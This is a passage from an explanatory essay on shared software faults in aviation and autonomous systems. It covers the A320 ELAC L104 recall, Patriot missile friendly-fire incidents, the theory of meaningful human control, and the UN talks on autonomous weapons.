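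Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed work. The repair had taken three days. Before that, the fleet kept flying with the fault for 29 days while engineers looked for the cause. During that search, on 11 November, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. SIDC cites an estimate that aircraft memory could have suffered about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. At that rate, a hypothetical flight computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours, and 3,000 aircraft with one such computer each would have a total of 180 errors an hour. None of the official accounts mentions a second pitch-down, so nearly all such errors must be harmless or corrected.

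All 6,000 aircraft had the same fault, but a particle strikes only one computer on one aircraft. If the L104 software had been left in place, it would probably have caused scattered incidents, with more of them during solar storms. The order to repair the aircraft stopped them together, whereas in Wuhan and off California the failure itself stopped the machines.

The cause is still not settled. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB appears not to have published a final report. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) guesses that L104 added a function that no other channel cross-checked, and that the software did not keep spare copies of critical data. Daniels helped write the main standard for aviation software. On the Airbus A380's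 landing gear, his team stored each critical value three times, once with every bit flipped. If a particle damaged one copy, the software could detect the damage and restore the value from another copy.

### Different computers on one aircraft

The A320 has long been the standard example of dissimilar redundancy. It carries two ELACs and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs), and either type can control the elevators. When the aircraft entered service in 1988, Thomson-CSF made the ELACs with Motorola processors, while SFENA and Aérospatiale made the SECs with Intel ones.

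Each computer also has two channels that run different software, according to slides by the Airbus engineer Traverse (2003). One channel issues commands and the other checks them. If the channels disagree by more than a set amount, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. As a backup to all five computers, a mechanical linkage to the rudder and the horizontal tail lets the crew keep flying while they try to restart the electronics. Airbus does not count this linkage in certification, so the computers have to meet the safety target without it.

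Some of this variety has been lost. The French avionics companies merged, and Thales now lists both the ELAC and the SEC among its products. The two computers still have different hardware and programs, but they now come from the same maker. Responsibility for the software is also divided. Thales told Reuters that the ELAC met Airbus's specifications and that the function in question relied on software outside Thales's responsibility.

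Dissimilar computers protect better against losing control than against a wrong command. If both ELACs on flight 1230 had shut down, the SECs could have flown the aircraft. But a computer that is still in control can move the elevators before anything detects the error. According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. If so, switching to the backup may have contributed to the incident.

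A backup is also of little use if it has failed and nobody has fixed it. Airbus' *Intermittent repetitive failure* (2022) describes an A320 whose crews reported a pitch fault in ELAC 1 on several flights. Mechanics could not reproduce the fault on the ground, so they reset the computer and released the aircraft each time. Then ELAC 2 developed a pitch fault as well, and the aircraft dropped into a control mode with fewer automatic protections.

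### Common mode analysis and assurance levels

Engineers analyze an aircraft's design for shared faults before it flies. Under ARP4761, the industry's safety assessment guideline, they draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. Suppose an accident requires two channels to fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. That rate is a tenth of the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion hours.

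Multiplying those two numbers is valid only if the channels fail independently, which common mode analysis checks. Engineers list what the channels share, such as a specification, a compiler, a type of chip or a mechanic who services both on the same night. For each item, they must change the design or show why one error could not disable both channels. A shared error that disabled both once in 100 million hours would put this pair at ten times the permitted failure rate, however reliable each channel was.

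Two companion analyses cover physical causes, one for events such as a fire or a burst tyre and the other for problems between neighbouring parts in the same compartment. According to Traverse's slides, Airbus separates the computers so that loose luggage or a spilled liquid cannot reach them all.

This arithmetic works poorly for software because nobody can measure a design error rate as low as one in a billion hours. Aviation regulators instead oversee how carefully a company develops its software. DO-178C, the standard Daniels helped to write, sets five assurance levels based on the worst effect a failure could have.

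| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Development objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew or some injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor, with a slightly heavier workload or some inconvenience | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

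Flight-control software belongs at Level A. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test, and trace all code back to a requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a command requires three conditions to be true, four tests are enough: one with all three true, and three with only one condition false, a different one each time.

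The level describes how carefully a program was developed, not how likely it is to fail, and the tests can only be as good as the requirements. If Daniels's guess about L104 is right, the requirements didn't call for enough protection of the new data, so the code could have met all of them, and more testing against them would not have found the gap.

### Where the standards run out

DO-178C relies on engineers writing requirements precise enough to trace to code. They can't fully do this for a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image, because nobody can specify how the pixels of every runway look in every light. Instead, the training images mostly define what the network should recognise. The network's behaviour then depends on millions of numbers, and engineers can't trace any of them to a particular instruction.

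Measuring how much of the code has run during testing also loses most of its value for a neural network. The network does nearly the same multiplications for every image, so one picture of a sunny runway could run almost all of its code without showing how it handles snow.

Common mode analysis is easier to adapt, but engineers would have to add training images, simulators and ancestor models to the list of shared items they check for, because comparing code would not reveal them. Even two networks that share nothing on the list might fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs did in the 1986 experiment.

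Regulators were still working on these problems as 2026 began. EASA had proposed "learning assurance", under which developers would provide evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model performs on data it has not seen. The agency's 2024 concept paper covered systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and left more independent systems for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation, running until February 2026, on its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap favours introducing AI gradually. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, which are harder to approve because they change after inspectors have tested them.

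Engineers have not settled the appropriate design assurance level (DAL) either. A slide on "Flying AI" in Traverse's May 2026 talk, *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, lists it as "DAL B?", with the question mark in the original (Traverse, 2026).

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Runtime assurance is a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft. A much simpler program monitors the flight and hands control to an equally simple backup if the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. Engineers then need Level A evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the backup. American F-16 fighters have carried a similar system since 2014, but it takes over from the pilot, rather than from a software controller, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

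Suppose a learned planner flies a drone over level ground, and the drone must never come within 30 metres of it. The drone is descending at v = 20 metres per second. The monitor needs t = 1 second to detect a problem and switch, and the backup can then slow the descent by a = 5 metres per second every second. Before it levels out, the drone will lose

vt + v²/2a = 20 × 1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 60 metres

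The monitor must therefore take over at a height of 90 metres. It works equally well whatever the cause of the planner's descent, such as a misread landmark or a flipped bit.

The monitor still needs a measure of the drone's height. Suppose it subtracts the height of the ground, taken from a stored map, from the drone's altitude above sea level. If the map puts the ground 100 metres too low, the monitor will calculate a height of 190 metres when the true height is 90. The drone would hit the ground before the monitor acted, because the calculated height at impact would be 100 metres, still ten metres above the height at which the monitor steps in. If the planner uses the same map, the error that sends the drone too low also disables the protection, even though the two programs share no code.

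A radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly, would expose the error. It measures downwards, so it would miss a cliff ahead, which a correct map would show. The monitor needs both the altimeter and the map, with a rule for when they give different heights. Using the lower height would usually be safest.

Bad data can also make a protective program intervene when nothing is wrong. In October 2008, one of three units supplying flight data on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, began sending false spikes in the angle at which the wings met the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight-control software to treat the aircraft as close to a stall and push the nose down, injuring more than 100 passengers. SIDC describes how Airbus then redesigned the way the software processed those readings.

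The method also works only for limits that engineers can state simply. A monitor can keep a drone above 30 metres or outside a no-strike zone, but it can't determine whether a truck is military, because a program that could would be about as complex, and as hard to verify, as the one it checks.

### Recalling a learned model

The A320 recall concerned conventional code, and it was fast largely because the regulator, EASA, could name the one version of one computer that was affected, and airlines knew which aircraft had it. The makers of shared autonomy stacks could keep equally good records of which module runs in which machine. But a version number may not be enough to trace a fault in a learned model, because adapted copies can keep the original's blind spot under different names. A useful recall notice would have to cover every model derived from the faulty one.

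The airlines also had a trusted version to go back to, L103+, although it lacked the protection against loss of control that Airbus had written L104 to provide. Reverting to an older driving or targeting model would likewise bring back whatever mistakes its successor had fixed, and the company would have to decide which set of errors was worse.

One benefit of slow updates was a smaller recall. More than 5,000 of the about 11,300 A320-family jets in operation did not need the repair. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that earlier software and a newer type of ELAC were unaffected. If a robotaxi company installs every new release on all its cars at once, none will be running the old version when a fault appears. Updating part of the fleet first would preserve some of the protection that the airlines had by accident.

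Grounding worked because an airliner is safe once it has landed. About 3,000 of the jets were in the air when Airbus issued its warning, and they could finish their flights before the repair. An airline can cancel a jet's next flight, but a military unit under attack may have to choose between a defence system with a known fault and no defence.

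## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and what human control requires

Patriot, a ground-based radar and missile defence system from Raytheon, had sometimes mistaken aircraft for missiles in tests before US Army crews took it to the Iraq war in 2003. The Army had not fully corrected this known fault or taught its crews to expect it. Within eleven days, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets and killed three people, with humans in or on the loop both times.

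In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, led the Army's study of how its crews came to make these mistakes.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was heading straight for the battery. The crew launched a missile in self-defence.

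The Patriot software identified missiles by flight path and other criteria, including whether the object answered an electronic identification request. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. A descending Tornado that did not answer the identification request met these criteria.

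The jet's transponder should have answered an encrypted request, but it had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have sent an unencrypted request, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and had incomplete information about the airspace.

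The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the decision, but the British figure is probably more reliable because the board had statements from British and American witnesses. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

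On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile. A command centre and, seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. According to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

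The reports were probably not independent. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The second battery therefore offered little protection against the first one's mistake, just as a second copy of a program offers little protection against a bug in the first.

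After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker then found the F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

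The Washington Post instead reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley and the official summary may be describing the same order, with Hawley explaining what the director meant and the summary recording its effect.

### Why the crews trusted the software

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units wrongly fired on friendly aircraft twice, or about once per 20,500 sorties. But those aircraft were two of Patriot's 11 targets, or 18%. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a very low error rate per flight can still make a large share of the shots wrong.

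The Army had taught its crews to trust the system far more than that. The British board found that crews were trained to react quickly and engage early, with little practice in recognising false alarms. Hawley writes that instructors drilled routines at the expense of judgement, and that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

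Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour partly to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and accept its recommendations without checking. Long periods without trouble encourage this bias. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Automation bias can't be the whole explanation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a missile symbol, no answer from the aircraft and little outside information, so even a sceptical crew might have found no reason to doubt the display. *Machine Failing* considers it unlikely that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much. It puts more blame on how Raytheon and the Army developed the software, because users tested it only when its basic design was too expensive to change. The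 Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but more control would have helped this crew only if they had also had more information or time.

### Tracking and tracing

US rules required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined the term. In practice, he writes, it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a stricter test, which has become influential in research on automated driving as well as weapons.

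Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug may not meet this standard, because even a strong reason to stop might not change what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

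*Tracking* requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children at the target. The system must detect children if they are there, not report them if they aren't, and change its behaviour accordingly. Getting the answer right once isn't enough. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. It worked well on similar photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

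*Tracing* requires a link from the system's behaviour to at least one person who designed or used it and who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for deciding to drink before driving. Similarly, responsibility for a machine's mistake may lie with an engineer or commander who made a decision years earlier.

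Patriot failed the tracking condition in both shootdowns. The reason to shoot at an anti-radiation missile is that it may destroy the battery, but the software responded to a flight path and a silent transponder, which a friendly jet could also have. The failure was even clearer when the director ordered the launchers readied, because the system carried out his command in a way that defeated his reason for giving it.

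Tracing is harder to judge because the people who knew most about the fault were not the ones deciding whether to fire.

| People | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch crews | The symbol on the display and the lack of an answer | Hold fire, with about a minute to decide in the Tornado case |
| Tactical director | That several units reported a missile, but apparently not that the batteries would fire automatically | Keep the launchers on standby |
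| Developers and Army officials | That tests had shown misclassifications | Change the software or warn the crews |
| Hawley | That relying on automatic mode was dangerous, as he had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper | Advise |

The developers and officials come closest to meeting the condition, since they had access to the test results and the power to act on them. But the condition also requires someone to have understood that they were responsible for the consequences, and none of the accounts identifies such a person.

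The official response focused on the operators. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and had not been negligent. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command eventually said it would discipline nobody.

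The official report on the cruiser USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner showed a similar imbalance. According to *Machine Failing*, the 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

### From missiles to cars

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their conditions to cover self-driving cars too, and later work has developed this idea. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* bases control more on how closely a car's behaviour follows people's reasons than on who operates it. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, distinguishes moral reasons (such as respecting the rules) from strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational ones (steering). A car may follow some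 of these and not others. For example, it may take its driver home along the right route but change lanes too abruptly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the reasons of designers, legislators and others as well as the driver's, and these may conflict. Waymo's cars requested confirmation at dark junctions in San Francisco. This behaviour reflected their designers' reasons for caution but did not respond to the city's need to keep the roads clear for ambulances, a failure of tracking that appeared only at the level of the fleet.

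Tracing also depends on whether the vehicle has a driver. In a partly automated car, the driver is legally responsible but may not understand the system's limits. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, cite evaluations of commercial systems in which drivers often misjudged what the automation could do, while manufacturers used disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility.

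Responsibility for a driverless taxi has to be traceable to people in the company. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this kind of arrangement "human control-by-design", and its requirements include software testing, data recorders and operating permits. Waymo's engineers could explain the rule that produced the flood of requests, and changed it after the blackout. Responsibility was much easier to trace than in the Patriot case, although this did not prevent the stoppage.

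### When one stack serves both

An engineer from one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the sky was relatively clear and hesitation could have been disastrous. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for that task. Patriot operated in lower, more crowded airspace, and he believes the Army never fully understood the difference.

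This case shows that control logic can respond well to the reasons that matter in one setting and badly to those in another. Both systems were weapons, so it doesn't show a fault passing from civilian to military machines. Delft researchers use the term "moral operational design domain" for the situations in which a system can operate acceptably by both moral and technical standards. A shared autonomy stack would need a separate domain for each use.

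An invented example shows how a single update could improve one product and make another more dangerous. Let p be the probability that a detection is correct, b the harm prevented by acting on a correct detection, and c the harm done by acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average if

p > c/(b + c)

For a taxi, failing to brake for a vehicle might be 999 times as bad as braking for a shadow. With b = 999 and c = 1, the taxi should brake if the probability that the object is a vehicle exceeds 0.1%. A drone might have orders to attack vehicles in a field where families are sheltering in tents. If hitting a tent is 99 times as bad as missing a vehicle, then b = 1 and c = 99, and the drone should hold fire unless that probability exceeds 99%.

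Suppose the road team retrains the shared perception model to give blurred shapes higher scores so that the taxi misses fewer vehicles. One shape's score rises from 97% to 99.5%. The taxi brakes for it at both scores, so a braking test shows no change. The drone held fire at the old score but attacks at the new one, so if the shape is a tent, the update causes the drone to kill the family inside.

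The road engineers may not know that the drone uses their model. Developers can misjudge how people will use a system even within one domain. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The cause was a timing error in the battery's software that grew the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* recounts that specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

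Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give users a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make such checks possible. For a shared stack, the supplier would at least have to tell every customer when a common model changes, and someone who understands the weapon would have to test the new version before using it. Knowing the version number alone would not satisfy the tracing condition.

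Supervising many machines makes both conditions harder to meet. Someone who divides attention equally among 50 tracks has 1.2 seconds a minute for each. A commander may approve a plan before the drones have found a target, and a remote assistant may have a queue of waiting cars, so neither can consider every relevant fact. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that the way a system presents information can bias the person's judgement.

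### An experiment with silent failures

George and colleagues tested how well people supervise a car that fails without warning. They put 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. Each drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of rural road nine times, once manually and eight times with automated steering. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. During each automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect them, and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened.

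The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering, with four drives for each. In shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation gave up the wheel when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took over again after the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

Drivers with shared control reacted faster, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a larger time margin before a collision, by 0.35 standard deviations. This suggests that continuous involvement helps people notice and respond to failures. That involvement would be harder to arrange for someone supervising a whole fleet.

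After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that they had had sufficient control. Slower reactions went with higher ratings (p = 0.01), even after accounting for the type of steering, although the researchers had expected the opposite. This may be because drivers who felt comfortable with the automation watched it less closely. Whatever the cause, people's sense of control may be a poor measure of how well they can prevent an accident.

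George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the sample was small and came from one university community. They had also warned participants that the automation could cause collisions, and each drive lasted less than two minutes. Keeping watch through a long, uneventful shift is probably harder.

A later test of the real Patriot system provides less precise evidence. The Army had changed the software after the 2003 shootdowns and added a command post, but Hawley reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still too common. The crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required level of performance. Software changes and additional people were evidently not enough to solve the problem.

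### Measuring control and allowing for human error

Critics object that nobody knows how to measure meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of medical research, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons count, and that someone has to decide how reliably a system must respond to those reasons. The experiment by George and colleagues also suggests that asking operators whether they feel in control could give misleading results.

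Engineers can still test parts of the tracking condition by changing one relevant fact and checking whether the machine's behaviour changes appropriately. *CARE Drive* (2026) provides a framework for testing whether vision-language models used in driving respond to human reasons. For Patriot, engineers could have simulated a descending friendly jet with its transponder switched off. The Army's main problem was that it failed to act on its own tests, which had already revealed the risk of such a mistake.

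Tracing could also be partly tested. A company could name the person responsible for a release and ask them to predict what the system will do in several difficult cases. Wrong predictions would show that they did not understand the system well enough. Correct predictions would be weaker evidence that they did, since the cases might not resemble the next accident.

Another objection is that human judgement is unreliable. Several members of the Vincennes crew reported that the Iranian airliner was descending when it was climbing. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after misidentifying it, and a second missile missed another jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The first jet's crew ejected and survived. Task & Purpose reports that the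 ship had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot had similarly misidentified jets as missiles in 2003.

Adding human approval can also make a defence too slow. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. After the order, no more missiles arrived that Patriot needed to intercept.

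Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not require a person to make every decision. Under their account, using software that responds to the relevant reasons better than a hurried operator does may improve tracking, as long as someone understands the software and takes responsibility for it. Other scholars they cite disagree and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

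For Patriot, the more flexible view seems better. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a large ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators, but not its indiscriminate use among friendly aircraft. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew. Commanders could have used the test results to weigh those risks before the war, instead of leaving the crew to weigh them within a minute.

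## The UN talks and US policy on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate agreements called protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. In November 2026 most members wanted to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States opposed it. The United States' own policy is a Pentagon directive that binds US forces, but the Pentagon can change it.

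### How "meaningful" dropped out

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements for it: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. The group acknowledged that these elements did not settle how much control was enough.

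Governments could therefore accept the idea while disagreeing about what it required. A report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) describes broad agreement in the early talks that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but much less clarity about the type and degree of control. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, argues that "control" is stronger than "judgment", and that "meaningful" depends less on context than "appropriate". The Pentagon has preferred "appropriate" and "judgment" since 2012.

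The UN drafts moved closer to the Pentagon's wording. A December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates describing the version adopted in September 2026 spoke of "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the adopted version also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those references had covered most of the first of Article 36's four elements.

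### The Seventh Review Conference

A group of government experts wrote the adopted text, spending 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible agreement. Support for turning these into a treaty grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's members (55%).

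The members met on 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Ireland led a group of 50 states that wanted the experts to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day.

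Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of the final night. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority first gave up the word "protocol" in favour of an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still told the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. When the conference ended shortly before 5 a.m., it had asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by the end of 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after it is drafted.

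Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". It goes further than the previous mandate, which required only elements. A mandate to negotiate would have settled the aim, though any member could still have vetoed the finished treaty. Without one, the experts may spend much of the two years arguing about what kind of document they are writing.

### Who wants what, and why

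Russia argues that the existing laws of war apply in full to weapons that use AI. At a September meeting, its delegate said he saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of accurate weapons, but it is no reason to reject a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

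The United States favours voluntary standards. At the same meeting, its delegate praised the experts' definition of autonomous weapons and their paragraphs on human judgement, but said they needed more time to work out how the law applies. The US government distrusts international regulation of AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one, warning that it could lead to global governance.

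Some other states have narrower worries. India does not want rules that hold back civilian research or stigmatise the technology. Türkiye opposes a binding agreement and put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require companies to share source code or training data.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. Jurist more cautiously describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, says more than 100 states were pushing for a new law. Most governments at the conference held that existing laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria also fears that without common rules, each country will interpret the law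 in its own way.

Campaigners want more than the experts' elements contain. The ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but an ordinary truck becomes a lawful target only through its use, so the rule would not allow a drone to choose one by itself. The order in Scout AI's demonstration to destroy a blue truck would probably break this rule. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using such weapons.

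The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. Løvold thinks states that are serious about rules will now have to do this. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks among several forums. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but it could still affect American suppliers, because foreign customers bound by it would have to refuse software that broke its rules.

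### The experts' text, clause by clause

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person has set the parameters of the target.

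The experts refined this definition until the last day. In a UN transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a particular group of targets that people have picked out, such as one formation of vehicles, from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. Only the second is clearly covered. If Scout AI's commander had a particular truck in mind, the order by itself might fall outside the definition. But software capable of searching for and attacking any blue truck would be covered.

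The December draft calls for states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records a similar earlier list without the number of attacks. That addition bears most directly on common-cause failure. If 50 drones have the same recognition fault and each may attack twice, they could make 100 wrongful attacks without exceeding their limits. A limit of ten attacks for the whole group would prevent 90 of them. The draft's phrase "scale of the operation" could mean a group limit, but this is unclear.

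**The power to intervene.** States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone that shuts down after ten minutes would therefore comply even if nobody could stop it sooner. One reason to allow this alternative is that an enemy can jam the signal that tells a drone to stop. But if the commander noticed a mistake after one minute, the drone could still act on it for another nine.

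**Changes during a mission.** The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning while in use. The ICRC (2026) considers weapons that can do this potentially indiscriminate by nature, because their users can't predict what they will do. This clause would not cover an over-the-air update, because the engineers who send it are intervening.

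The draft calls for testing, including realistic simulation, and for training so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do. It also calls for measures against automation bias, which Hawley found among Patriot crews. It sets no passing standard for the tests and doesn't require anyone independent of the developer to run them.

Nearly all of these measures are worded as things states "should" do. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted them to become legal duties, and pointed out that Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to review new weapons. Türkiye and the United States, among others, have not joined that protocol.

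The adopted version is weaker in ways that matter for shared software, because it lost the passages that came closest to applying to a company before an army used its product. In the UN's transcript of 3 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that he had removed a paragraph covering manufacturing because some states objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also lost its references to design and development.

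A week after the adoption, France listed what the text still lacked, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and technical details of testing. The US delegate also said the experts had not agreed on when and how to review modifications.

### Directive 3000.09

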